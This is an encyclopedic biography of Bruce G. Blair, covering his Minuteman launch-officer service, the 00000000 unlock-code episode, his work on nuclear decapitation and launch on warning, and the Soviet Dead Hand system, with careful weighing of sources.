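# Bruce G. Blair (1947–2020): Minuteman launch officer, nuclear command scholar and co-founder of Global Zero

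## Blair's career in outline and his service as a missile officer

Bruce Gentry Blair (16 November 1947 – 19 July 2020) was an American specialist in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state orders its nuclear weapons to launch or keeps them from launching. As a young Air Force officer, he worked in a launch bunker for Minuteman intercontinental missiles, which the US keeps in underground silos. He spent the rest of his working life studying how such weapons might be fired by mistake, and later campaigned for their abolition through Global Zero, an organisation he co-founded.

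Much of the praise for Blair comes from friends. In an obituary from his last employer, the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (*Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2020), colleagues credited him with showing that ordinary nuclear policy created the danger of accidental war. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets secret documents released, calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads arrive. A tribute from George Lee Butler probably counts for more because Butler, as the first commander of US Strategic Command, had run the war plans that Blair criticized. Von Hippel (2023) reports in *Bruce Blair* that Butler said he had helped Blair as far as secrecy allowed.

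The table below draws mainly on the Princeton obituary, a 2015 biographical note published by the scientists' disarmament movement Pugwash, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Bruce G. Blair* (1999). The date for Global Zero comes from Leone's *Bruce Blair, Washington Disarmament Dean, Dies Suddenly* (2020).

| Years | Education or post |
|---|---|
| 1947 | Born in Creston, Iowa |
| 1970 | Bachelor's degree in communications, University of Illinois |
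| 1970–74 | US Air Force: a year as support officer for an airborne command post in Nebraska; Minuteman launch control officer in Montana, 1972–74 |
| 1974–84 | Doctorate in operations research at Yale, with five years' leave at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute |
| 1982–85 | Project director, Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress |
| about 1985 | Some months at the Defense Department |
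| 1987–2000 | Senior fellow, Brookings Institution |
| 1999 | MacArthur Fellowship |
| from 2000 | President of the Center for Defense Information; founder and president of the World Security Institute |
| 2007 | Co-founder of Global Zero |
| 2011–17 | Member of the Secretary of State's International Security Advisory Board |
| 2013–20 | Research scholar, Program on Science and Global Security, Princeton University |
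| 2020 | Died in Philadelphia, aged 72 |

The Defense Department entry is approximate. Blair mentioned the job in an interview for the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*, and a notice of his 1985 book, *Strategic command and control*, lists him as a department official at the time.

### Which years in the Air Force?

Accounts of his military service disagree. According to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, first in Montana and "later" in Nebraska. The National Park Service gives the same dates in nearly the same wording, so the two can hardly be treated as independent sources.

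The longer span, 1970 to 1974, has better support. Pugwash printed it while Blair was alive and could have objected. *Bruce Blair* (Sleight, Mian and von Hippel, 2020), an obituary published in the *Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* three weeks after his death, also gives these dates and divides them into one year at headquarters in Nebraska, then service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from 1972 to 1974. Mian and von Hippel had also written the Princeton obituary, so their August version looks like a correction of their July one. *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018) gives 1972 to 1974 for launch duty alone, and somebody probably mistook those years for the whole of his service.

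Blair's own recollections suggest that he served in Nebraska before Montana. The MacArthur Foundation lists the postings in that order, but von Hippel (2023) reverses them. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair says he was in a Montana bunker in October 1973 and left the Air Force in 1974, which leaves very little time for a year in Nebraska afterwards.

### Looking Glass

The Nebraska job was at Offutt Air Force Base, home of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. Blair was a support officer for the flights of Looking Glass, a command post that SAC kept in the air around the clock with a general aboard. If the bunkers that controlled the Minuteman missiles failed or were destroyed in an attack, the aircraft's crew could launch all 1,000 missiles.

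In *MAD FICTION*, a review of a book on nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, Blair (2014) recalled that nobody in the unit had much confidence in the aircraft. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the United States might have burned out the plane's electronics and brought it down. Even if the plane survived, it might have lacked the radio range to pass on the order. This account rests on Blair's memory after forty years, although Schlosser's book raises the same doubt.

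The review also describes six Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. In a war, the airborne command post was to fly there and radio the launch order to the local crews. The crews controlling the six missiles would then read the order aloud into a recorder and fire the missiles, which would broadcast the recording over a wide area. Schlosser had presented the missiles as the fallback if the aircraft failed to get the order out. Blair replied that they depended heavily on the aircraft getting the order to the crews.

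### How a Minuteman crew launched

At Malmstrom, Blair moved to an underground launch control center, a bunker from which a two-person crew controls a group of Minuteman missiles. Each bunker had ten silos, which together made a "flight", and five flights made a squadron of fifty missiles, according to a National Park Service (2022) handbook on a South Dakota missile wing built to the same plan. The silos there were four to fourteen miles from the bunker. Blair's crew controlled ten missiles directly and had backup responsibility for the squadron's other forty. His bunker was also an alternate command post for Malmstrom's wing of 200 missiles, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* obituary.

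The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes how arriving officers took the elevator down, shouted through an eight-ton blast door and relieved the crew inside. Each put his own padlock on a metal box, so neither could open it alone. The outgoing crew handed over a card with the day's secret code, the keys and two revolvers. Before 1977 a tour could last forty hours. Craig Manson, a former officer, remembered alternating eight-hour stretches, for a total of twenty-four hours below ground and sixteen above. This is consistent with the "24-hour shifts underground" in Blair's obituary.

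A launch would have begun with an alarm and a coded message over the loudspeaker. Both officers had to decode the message and check it against authentication codes, which they kept locked up with the keys. Once they agreed that the order was valid, they took out the two keys, strapped themselves into their chairs against the shock of a nearby explosion, and prepared the missiles. Turning the keys alone would not launch them, because a Minuteman did not recognise a launch command until a crew member had "enabled" it with a separate switch (Blair 2015, citing the crew manual of June 1973). The lock behind that switch needed an eight-digit code, and Blair said SAC left the code at eight zeros. After the missiles were enabled, the commander counted down and the officers turned their keys together. The key switches were twelve feet apart, so one person could not work both.

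Even then, the missiles normally could not launch. The crew had cast one "vote", and a second had to come from another bunker or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Once it came, gas generators would throw open the 80-ton silo doors and the missiles would launch on a flight of about half an hour.

Blair (2008), in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer*, pointed out that a single crew could launch all fifty missiles of a squadron if its bunker was the only one to survive an attack, or if the other crews did nothing to stop it. Popular accounts of the launch procedure tend to omit this exception and stress that four people in two places had to agree. A timer made the exception possible. According to Blair's 2014 review, a single crew's vote started a delay of at least thirty minutes, and the squadron fired if no surviving crew cancelled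 the vote before the delay ended. He worried that confusion, sabotage or sleep could keep a surviving crew from cancelling it.

A nuclear command and control system must always fire its weapons when a proper authority orders it, even with half the system in ruins, and must never fire them otherwise. In 1963 a magazine writer, quoted by the National Park Service, said the Air Force wanted an officer who would fire in the chaos of nuclear combat "and not before." Requiring a second crew's vote guards against a rogue or mistaken crew, but it also means an enemy could block a valid order by destroying the crews whose consent is needed. The designers therefore included a timer that let one crew act alone after a wait, which gave up part of the second vote's protection. No timer setting removes the problem, because a longer wait gives other crews more time to veto a bad launch but also gives enemy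 warheads more time to reach the silos.

### Sixty seconds

Blair told the National Park Service in 2015 that his crew could decode an order, get out the keys and codes, and arm, target and fire the missiles in 60 seconds. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* puts the Minuteman II launch sequence at "less than five minutes", and the Park Service's account gives the same figure. Both figures can be right, since five minutes is an upper limit and covers the crew's whole task. Blair told Harshaw (2017), in *Trump and the Nuclear Football*, that land-based missiles would start leaving their silos "a minute or two" after the order went out. The one-minute figure is best read as the time a well-drilled crew would need if nothing went wrong.

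Each Minuteman II missile the crews would have fired carried one 1.2-megaton warhead. Its yield was about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 15 kilotons.

- One warhead: 1,200 ÷ 15 = 80 Hiroshima bombs.
- The ten missiles under direct control: 12 megatons, or 800 Hiroshima bombs.
- All fifty: 60 megatons, or 4,000 Hiroshima bombs.

The obituaries also differ on how each warhead's yield compared with the Hiroshima bomb's. Princeton's gives a ratio of 100 to one, and the Bulletin's gives roughly 80. In his interview Blair said 50, then 100, then settled on 80, which matches his own figures. The fifty warheads' combined yield of 60 megatons is more than that of the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 50 megatons. Comparing yields overstates the difference in damage, though, because the area a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield. One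 of these warheads would have wrecked about 18 or 19 times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did, and fifty of them, spread over separate targets, more than 900 times.

### October 1973

Relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good while Blair was at Malmstrom, but in October 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel, and the US government feared that the Soviet Union would send forces to help Egypt. In the early morning of 25 October, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger put US forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers on the alert, notes that this was above the usual level but below the DEFCON 2 of the Cuban missile crisis, and that President Nixon may have played no part in the decision.

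Blair told the National Park Service that the order reached him on duty underground just before midnight. He decoded it and was startled to see that it was valid, which was rare. He and his crewmate opened the safe, took out the codes for checking a launch order and then the launch keys, and strapped themselves into their chairs in case a nuclear explosion shook the bunker. In training, one alert had always led to the next, and he described a "Pavlovian" excitement as they waited for it. He said they were "kind of worried" that a nuclear exchange had begun, but no launch order came.

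The alert changed very little in the bunker. Having the safe open and the keys out would have saved the crew only a few seconds, because the missiles were already close to peak readiness on any ordinary night. The alert may have had some value as a signal to Moscow.

The outline of Blair's account is secure, because newspapers reported the alert at once and several government documents confirm it. The scene in the bunker rests on his memory. SAC's chronology of the crisis was little help in checking it, because the Air Force was still redacting references to the alert in 2009, which Burr called preposterous. The version Blair gave the Park Service is more reliable than what he told Harshaw in 2017, when he described a "false alarm" in 1973 that had put the entire strategic force "on the brink of launch". If he meant the October night, both phrases are wrong, because Schlesinger and Kissinger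 raised the alert on purpose and DEFCON 3 was well short of the brink of launch. He may have had some other incident in mind.

### Riding out an attack or firing first

Blair told the National Park Service that the missiles stood at such readiness in peacetime because SAC was poised to launch on warning. The missiles would leave while the enemy's warheads were still in flight, and those warheads would fall on empty silos. The public, he said, believed that the United States would ride out a Soviet attack and then fire back with whatever survived. This distinction between launching on warning and riding out an attack runs through all his later work.

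A government that plans to ride out an attack can wait until it knows for certain that warheads have exploded, but it needs missiles and communications that can survive the explosions. Launching on warning removes the need for survivable missiles, but the government must then act on satellite and radar reports within the half hour or less that the enemy missiles take to arrive, and it cannot recall its own missiles if the reports were false. A crew that needs only one minute to launch makes sense mainly under a policy of launch on warning.

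It is less certain that launch on warning was already policy while Blair was a launch officer. He told Harshaw that the United States had adopted it in the early 1970s, regardless of what the government said. Von Hippel dates the change to the late 1970s, when the Pentagon concluded that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy many of the silos. The crews' speed doesn't establish when the policy began, because SAC could have trained them to fire in a minute well before any president planned to rely on that speed.

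The distinction did not change the crew's job. When Jacobson asked Blair what launch duty had taught him, he talked about the speed of the process and said there was "really no latitude to question an order." A crew could use the codes to check that an order was authentic, but not whether the attack it answered was real. Blair had time to think about that during long shifts underground.

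## Unlock codes and the vulnerability of command, 1974 to 1987

After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair wrote letters urging it to consider what terrorists could do if they got into a Minuteman bunker, and he later pressed the point through intermediaries in Congress. His concern at that stage was an unauthorized launch. During his doctorate at Yale he also took up the opposite danger, that a president's launch order might never reach the crews. Safeguards against unauthorized launch, such as unlock codes and the second crew's vote, can also block a valid launch.

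### The 1977 article on terrorism

Blair published his worries about unauthorized launch in September 1977 with Garry Brewer, who taught at Yale's School of Organization and Management, where Blair was a graduate student. In *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, Blair and Brewer (1977) argued that governments had focused on the danger of terrorists building a bomb from stolen uranium or plutonium, and had paid little attention to terrorists seizing finished weapons or the means of launching them. They used Minuteman as their example because it was perhaps the best-protected nuclear force in the West, so weak safeguards there would cast doubt on the other forces too.

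By their reckoning, a few disloyal insiders could do a great deal of harm unless the Air Force had strict safeguards in place:

| Act | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|
| Take the safeties off the arming mechanisms of a whole squadron, or help thieves reach a warhead | One |
| Send a forged launch order to every SAC missile crew, or cancel the president's valid codes | Two, in separate bunkers |
| Fire up to fifty missiles | Four, in two bunkers of the same squadron |

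The forged order is the most alarming entry because honest crews would fire the missiles. It was conceivable because every bunker held the codes and message formats that crews used to check whether an order was real. Launching the missiles did not require those codes, and two crews turning their keys together could launch one in about eight seconds. A single crew would have had to wait "a matter of hours", longer than the minimum of half an hour or more that Blair gave in 2014.

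Thousands of visitors without security clearance also toured working launch control centers each year. They had to give a name and social security number, which the Air Force did not usually check, and as many as eight could be inside at once. No known rule kept groups from visiting several of a squadron's centers at the same time. The launch procedures were unclassified, and armed help might be hours away. Blair and Brewer compared the crews to airline pilots before airport screening, who could do little about a hijacker once he was on board.

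Blair and Brewer admitted that nuclear terrorism was unlikely in the near future. But terrorists holding a bunker might not need to launch anything, because a government that could not rule out a launch might give in to their demands. The two also warned that they were describing the recent past. Officials had repeatedly assured them of "appropriate actions" in response to their critique, but would not say what these were.

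Their first recommendation was a lock that would open only with a code held at a high level of command and sent with the launch order. It would have stopped the four conspirators in the table and made a forged order useless, though it would not have kept anyone from seizing a bunker or stealing a warhead. But they warned that if only the national leadership could release the code, a well-executed Soviet strike on the leadership might disable the whole retaliatory force. They therefore wanted the authority to release it placed as high as possible without endangering the command system. If that meant giving it to generals, they thought the public should know and debate it.

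### Eight zeros

The code 00000000 appears in the column Blair published in February 2004. He and Brewer had never mentioned it. They wrote that the launch control centers had no such locks, and that a version called the "Permissive Enable System" was on its way. A month before the column appeared, Blair asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, about the Minuteman locks, and McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation. Blair then told him that SAC had installed them and set them all to zero, so everyone knew the combination. McNamara answered, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

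Blair is the only source for the conversation, and it is evidence only of what McNamara had believed. Blair's two accounts of the locks conflict less than they seem to. A lock can't stop a launch crew that knows the combination, and every crew knew it, so in 1977 he may not have counted it as a lock.

Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied the history of these devices, objected to Blair calling the Minuteman lock a permissive action link. Bellovin (2004) wrote in *The secret code is 00000000* that a permissive action link is part of the bomb, behind its tamper-resistant barrier. The Minuteman device was a "use control system", which governs the missile, so anyone who removed the warhead would have left the lock behind.

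Washington first wanted permissive action links for weapons on allied soil, where a host government might turn hostile or an invading army might overrun the base. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), a blog article by Commonplace Facts. The order did not cover Minuteman missiles in Montana, so some retellings are wrong to say that SAC defied it there. Blair complained in 2004 that SAC had defeated McNamara's locks. Bellovin did not doubt that the code was all zeros. It did not surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock would block a launch in wartime.

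The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, which drew on *Foreign Policy* magazine. The military also said that a launch requires codes that the Air Force does not keep in the control centers.

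Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the edition in force in June 1973, the normal setting of the eight code dials on the "launch enable panel" is 00000000, and a photograph shows them in that position. In step five of the launch checklist, a crew member unlocked the missiles by turning a switch on the panel 45 degrees. The checklist had no step for dialing in a code. The March 1978 manual has a new step, 16A, in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair said this was the first reference to unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

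He also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, in which the historians wrote that the command needed to remove "the launch enable code" from the bunkers and install a remodelled panel. The new panel would work only with a code sent in the launch order. The Air Force had sent Congress a picture of the new panel and said the procedure dated from the 1970s, without mentioning that anything had changed in 1977.

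These documents show that Blair was right on the most important point. Before the change, a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a code from outside the bunker. The literal claim about the zeros is a little less certain. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" for transmission to the missiles. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that on the consoles of the 1990s, enabling a missile took both an unlock code and a secure code in the panel. If the older panel also stored a secure code, the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, and the missiles may have received some other number. The Air Force's sentence would then be true but misleading, because any crew member could release the stored code by turning the switch. The Air Force doesn't seem to have offered this defence.

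Blair's comparison has a smaller weakness. His 1973 manual is for the Minuteman II and his 1978 manual is for the Minuteman III, so they are not two editions of the same book. SAC's history makes up for most of this because it describes the same change of equipment.

The manuals don't show why SAC left the dials at zero. Blair said SAC did it on purpose, to get around the safeguard. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted by Commonplace Facts, judged Blair right on the larger history, since SAC generally resisted technical safeguards that might interfere during a war. That pattern makes Blair's explanation likely, but it is not direct evidence about these dials.

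### Rivet Save

Blair's obituaries credit him with getting the code changed in 1977. So does Bellovin (2025), who writes in *When your security is too secure* that Blair "blew the whistle to Congress and real code numbers were used." Blair himself only suggested a connection in the 2004 column, where he described his article with Brewer and then wrote, "The locks were activated in 1977." In 2015 he instead attributed the change to a cost-cutting program called Rivet Save.

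Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining officers would go on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one member of each two-person crew sleep during a shift. According to the *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988*, SAC cut the authorized crew force by about 600 between October 1977 and March 1978 and shortened the tour from 36 hours to 24. The program reduced crew strength by a third.

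The Air Force's two-man rule required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. Blair said crews had been breaking the rule all along by napping. Bellovin had read that launch officers also knew how to work both key switches alone, despite the distance between them. An officer could fasten a spoon to one key, tie a string to the spoon, and pull the string while turning the other key by hand. If that is true, an officer whose partner was asleep would have had hours to try it. Requiring a code from outside the bunker would prevent a launch by this method.

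The article cannot have prompted the change, because Strategic Air Command recorded that Boeing received permission to start making the modified panels in February 1976, nineteen months before the article appeared. The same record refers to modifying a panel, which fits Blair's photograph of an older one, although the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* describes the panel as an addition made "in later years".

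His letters are harder to rule out as a cause of the new panel, because he was writing to the Air Force from 1974, when engineers may still have been designing it. He and Brewer reported that officials had acted on their critique, and Bellovin called the official reaction "apparently swift". But SAC's chronology and the passage Blair quoted from its history both give the sleeping crew member as the reason for the new panel, and neither mentions outside criticism. Blair's complaints probably led to a review of security at the bunkers. They may also have strengthened the case for the panel, but Rivet Save is the better-documented cause and would probably have produced the new code without him.

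### Decapitation

The new panel made Blair and Brewer's warning about the leadership more pressing. Until 1977, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could still physically unlock its missiles, but afterwards it needed a code from someone who had survived the attack. An enemy might therefore prevent a launch by decapitation, an attack that destroys a country's leaders and command posts so that they cannot order retaliation.

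Blair studied the problem at Brookings, where he held a fellowship in 1977–78. He worked there with John Steinbruner, who published the article "Nuclear Decapitation" in the winter of 1981–82. Paul Bracken published a book on the problem in 1983, before Blair did. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* credits Bracken's book with raising many of the most fundamental issues, and Blair with exposing weaknesses in warning systems and command procedures.

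His doctoral thesis of 1984 had the title *Headless Horseman of the Apocalypse*. It established that the American command system was not robust, in the judgment of von Hippel (2023), in *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture 2023*. In May 1985 Brookings published Blair's book on the subject, *Strategic Command and Control*, which won the Edgar S. Furniss Award for a first book on security. Blair's argument in the book runs roughly as follows:

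1. The United States deters a Soviet first strike by being able to retaliate after it. Soviet leaders must expect unacceptable damage even if their surprise attack goes well.
2. American officials and analysts therefore concentrated on weapons. They estimated how many would survive an attack and judged the country's safety by that number.
3. A surviving weapon is of use only if somebody with authority learns of the attack, decides what to do, and gets the order to the people who control the weapon.
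4. A nuclear attack could break each of these links. It could destroy radars and satellites and burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and the people left would make mistakes and lose time. Some of the damage might be unintended, because parts of the command system stood close to the weapons.
5. The United States might therefore fail to retaliate effectively even though many of its weapons survived. Soviet leaders who understood this would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

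A count of weapons can mislead, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 4,000 warheads survive an attack and that there is an even chance of a launch order getting out. The number available for retaliation would be either 4,000 or zero, although the average is 2,000. Building twice as many missiles would raise the average to 4,000 but leave the chance of no retaliation at one half. To reduce that chance, the government would have to spend its money on command posts and communications instead.

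The argument also undercut American plans for a long, controlled nuclear war, with limited strikes and pauses for bargaining. Leaders could not fight such a war or negotiate an end to it if they could not find out what had been hit or reach their own forces.

The last step is the most doubtful. Soviet leaders would have gained from a first strike only if it stopped every American who could order retaliation from doing so, including the general aboard the airborne command post. Nobody could test that in advance, and a mistake would have led to their country's destruction. The claim in Brookings's summary of the book that vulnerable command "precludes" effective retaliation is too strong for the same reason. But a crisis is dangerous even if Soviet leaders doubt that a first strike would work. A president who merely suspects that no order will get through after the warheads land has a reason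 to launch on warning, and Soviet leaders who expect this have a reason to hurry too.

### Waiting a day

Alarm about decapitation was common by the time the book came out. The physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, complained in *Scientific American* that critics called the United States a paper tiger that could not retaliate, but less often explained how to make that outcome less likely (Carter 1985).

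In the near term, Blair recommended improving the command system so that it would not collapse under a first strike and could retaliate promptly. In the long term, he wanted the United States to delay retaliation by at least 24 hours, a policy he called "No Immediate Second Use".

The two goals are compatible if pursued in that order. A government whose command system may be destroyed within the hour cannot wait a day to respond, so it must first build a system that will last. It then no longer needs to act on the first radar reports. Leaders would recognize a false alarm when no warheads arrived, and after a real attack the survivors among them would have time to find out what had happened and consider what retaliation would achieve.

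Blair also thought a policy of delayed response would win support more easily than the programs of the Reagan years. He argued that preparing to win a long nuclear war would provoke Soviet countermeasures and meet strong resistance at home. Preparing for a delayed response was less provocative, in his view, and consistent with deterring attack by threatening assured destruction, a policy most Americans already accepted. He added that it would underline the "negligible military utility of nuclear weapons".

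Blair's proposal is much more attractive as protection against false alarms than as a plan for an actual war. The command system would have to keep working for a full day under attack. Many of the missiles in silos might be gone by then, so retaliation would depend mostly on submarines. Enforcing the delay would also be a problem. A frightened president could drop it in minutes if it were only a policy, but if engineers made an earlier launch impossible, an enemy would know that it had 24 hours to hunt for the surviving command posts.

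### The report the Pentagon burned

While finishing the thesis and the book, Blair also led a secret study for the Office of Technology Assessment. The study examined decapitation and whether the command system would keep working in a nuclear war. In 1986, after Blair had left, the office sent his draft to the Pentagon for a classification review. According to von Hippel, the Pentagon rushed a team over to seize every copy.

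Time's *Dangerous Document* reported that the Pentagon then raised the report's classification to "SIOP-ESI", a category for extremely sensitive information about the nuclear war plan. "This is the single most dangerous document I have ever seen," a senior officer told the magazine. Only the president and a few top defense officials could now see it. Congress's research office, which had commissioned the study, could no longer use it, and Blair, despite his top-secret clearance, was not allowed to read what he had written. An official collected copies and burned them in an incinerator in the offices of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though at least one copy presumably survived for the president to read.

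Von Hippel joked that the seizure endorsed Blair's thesis in the way that being "Banned in Boston" once endorsed films. The seizure is stronger evidence that Blair's details were right than that his conclusion was, because the government would have had reason to hide an accurate account of the weak points in American command from Moscow even if he had overestimated what a Soviet strike could do. Outsiders cannot check the report, because there is no sign that the government has released any of it. In November 2023 von Hippel said that it "never saw the light of day."

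## Launch on warning, the Dead Hand and taking missiles off alert

Blair returned to Brookings as a senior fellow in 1987 and stayed until 2000. His 1985 book had examined how an attack might keep the United States from retaliating. He now studied the precautions the American and Soviet militaries had taken to make sure they could still retaliate, and he came to see these precautions as more dangerous than the surprise attack both sides feared. The Soviet collapse helped his research because Russian officers began to talk. *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (Blair, 1993) drew on discussions with American and Russian experts, including Russians who had served as launch officers in the rocket forces and on submarines.

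### The case against launch on warning

Five steps lead from vulnerable missiles to an accidental war:

1. Accurate enemy missiles could destroy silos and command posts.
2. Commanders therefore plan to launch on warning.
3. Leaders would then have only minutes to decide.
4. Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
5. A leader may therefore order a launch because of a false alarm, and the other country would then retaliate against a real attack.

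Silos and headquarters were vulnerable. In his 2014 review, Blair noted that Schlosser had obtained many declassified "decapitation" studies, all of which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and cut its communications. But American submarines at sea were safe from attack and carried thousands of warheads, so losing the silos would not have disarmed the United States.

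Planners still wanted to fire early because their target list was so long. Blair gave the figures in *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995), excerpts of which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998). Planners generally wanted to be able to destroy at least 70 to 90 percent of the targets in each category. Forces on ordinary daily alert would destroy only 47 percent of the whole list if they rode out an attack, and 66 percent if the land-based missiles launched on warning. With 2,500 targets on the list in 1995, that is about 1,175 targets after riding out an attack and 1,650 after launching on warning. The extra 475 mattered to officers whose job was to cover the list, but they are unlikely to have mattered to a Russian leader deciding whether to attack.

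American officials denied that they planned to launch on warning. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan told planners not to "rely on" it in an "irrevocable manner", but to leave Moscow uncertain about how the United States would respond, according to the National Security Archive. The defense consultant Peter Huessy makes the same case more strongly, writing in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that American forces "are postured so we can always wait".

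Blair's claim was about what the military had prepared to do, whatever the directives allowed. He recalled practicing launch on warning "a hundred times" as a missile officer. General Butler later supported him, telling an interviewer that planners had "built a construct that powerfully biased the president's decision process" toward an early launch. A president could still have refused, so Huessy is right that nothing forced a quick launch. But Butler had run the system, so his account is better evidence of how it worked than official policy statements.

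The evidence is weaker for Moscow, although Blair thought the Russians relied on launch on warning more heavily than the Americans did. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that Soviet designers built their command system to ride out an attack. After an alarm, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The general staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch during an attack, but only after the first explosions.

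Podvig takes much of this from a book by Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet command specialist. Blair's Center for Defense Information published it in 2003. There are few written sources, and Russian practice may have changed since. In 2020 the Russian government listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, but Podvig cautions that this could be meant to keep an attacker guessing. On present evidence, Blair's argument fits American plans better than Soviet ones.

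Blair calculated that about 20 minutes would pass between the detection of Russian land-based missiles and the first explosions. Subtracting the time needed to send the order, fire the US missiles and let them fly clear of their bases left about ten minutes for discussion. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine could arrive in 15 minutes or less, which would leave almost no time for discussion.

### How dangerous were the false alarms?

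False alarms have happened repeatedly. In June 1980, a failed computer chip sent American command posts false reports of a Soviet missile attack twice in four days, as Borning (1987) describes. Both times, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. But according to Huessy, a Senate report that October found no alarm had ever led to a "Missile Attack Conference", the emergency call that would bring in the president.

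Blair's favorite example was a false alarm in Russia on 25 January 1995, when radar crews in the north of the country detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast, near waters that American missile submarines sometimes patrolled. It was a scientific probe for studying the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the radar crews had not received it. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote that President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" was activated for the first time in an emergency. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea.

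Podvig accepts that the radar detected the rocket and probably set off an alarm, but he doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase. Yeltsin said the next day that he had, but no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed this. There is some evidence, which Podvig takes from a note Blair sent him in 2014, that aides only showed Yeltsin how it worked the day after the launch. Blair had apparently had doubts much earlier. *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper he wrote for a congressional commission around 1998, calls the incident the most serious of its kind, but the attached outline lists it with the query "how serious?"

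So the 1995 alarm does not show that Yeltsin nearly started a war. Podvig adds that Soviet and Russian operators knew their equipment was unreliable and tended to disbelieve it, which made a mistaken launch less likely. Blair agreed that good relations gave leaders more reason to doubt an alarm, but he worried about a false alarm during a crisis, when an attack would seem plausible and the same officers might trust their screens. Nobody can be sure from past alarms how they would behave then, and Blair never claimed he could calculate the risk.

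By the mid-1990s he also feared that Russia was losing control of its weapons. Only three of its nine modern warning radars worked. Utility managers had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and seven times in the autumn of 1996 thieves disrupted operations by digging up communications cables for the metal. Blair thought hungry and demoralized officers might ignore safety rules or seize the weapons. The complete breakdown he feared did not happen. Podvig points out that Russia brought thousands of shorter-range weapons home from abroad in those years, apparently without an accident, although he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported.

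### The Dead Hand

Blair made his best-known disclosure in the *New York Times* on 8 October 1993. His article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), described a secret Soviet system, still in service, for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Russians called it Perimeter, or informally the Dead Hand. Yarynich, who had been assigned in 1984 to perfect it, had cautiously given Blair key details, according to the journalist David Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012). Blair wrote that American officials had corroborated the main points.

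As he described it, the system would work like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff in Moscow sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the missiles' unlock codes and enables the bunker to act on its own.
2. Instruments at the bunker register whether communications with the general staff have broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
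3. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Communications rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. They fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes and broadcast it.
5. The nuclear missiles fire when they receive the signal, without any action by their own crews.

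The Soviet military tested the sequence on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The American radio missiles in Missouri also relayed launch orders, but crews had to launch them and then fire the nuclear missiles too.

Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could be launched "automatically" if the top commanders died, but that a small team had to be in the bunker "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated. He did not explain whether the team could refuse, and therefore whether the Soviet Dead Hand passed the launch decision to junior officers or could start a nuclear war by itself.

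Yarynich published a reply, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", in the *New York Times* in February 1994. Hoffman's obituary describes him visiting Perimeter's deep concrete bunkers, where a handful of duty officers might have to decide whether to retaliate. Podvig reports that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on in a period of threat and telling the United States, to discourage an attack on the leadership. Soviet documents show that top leaders did not support the idea and that the system never operated in that mode.

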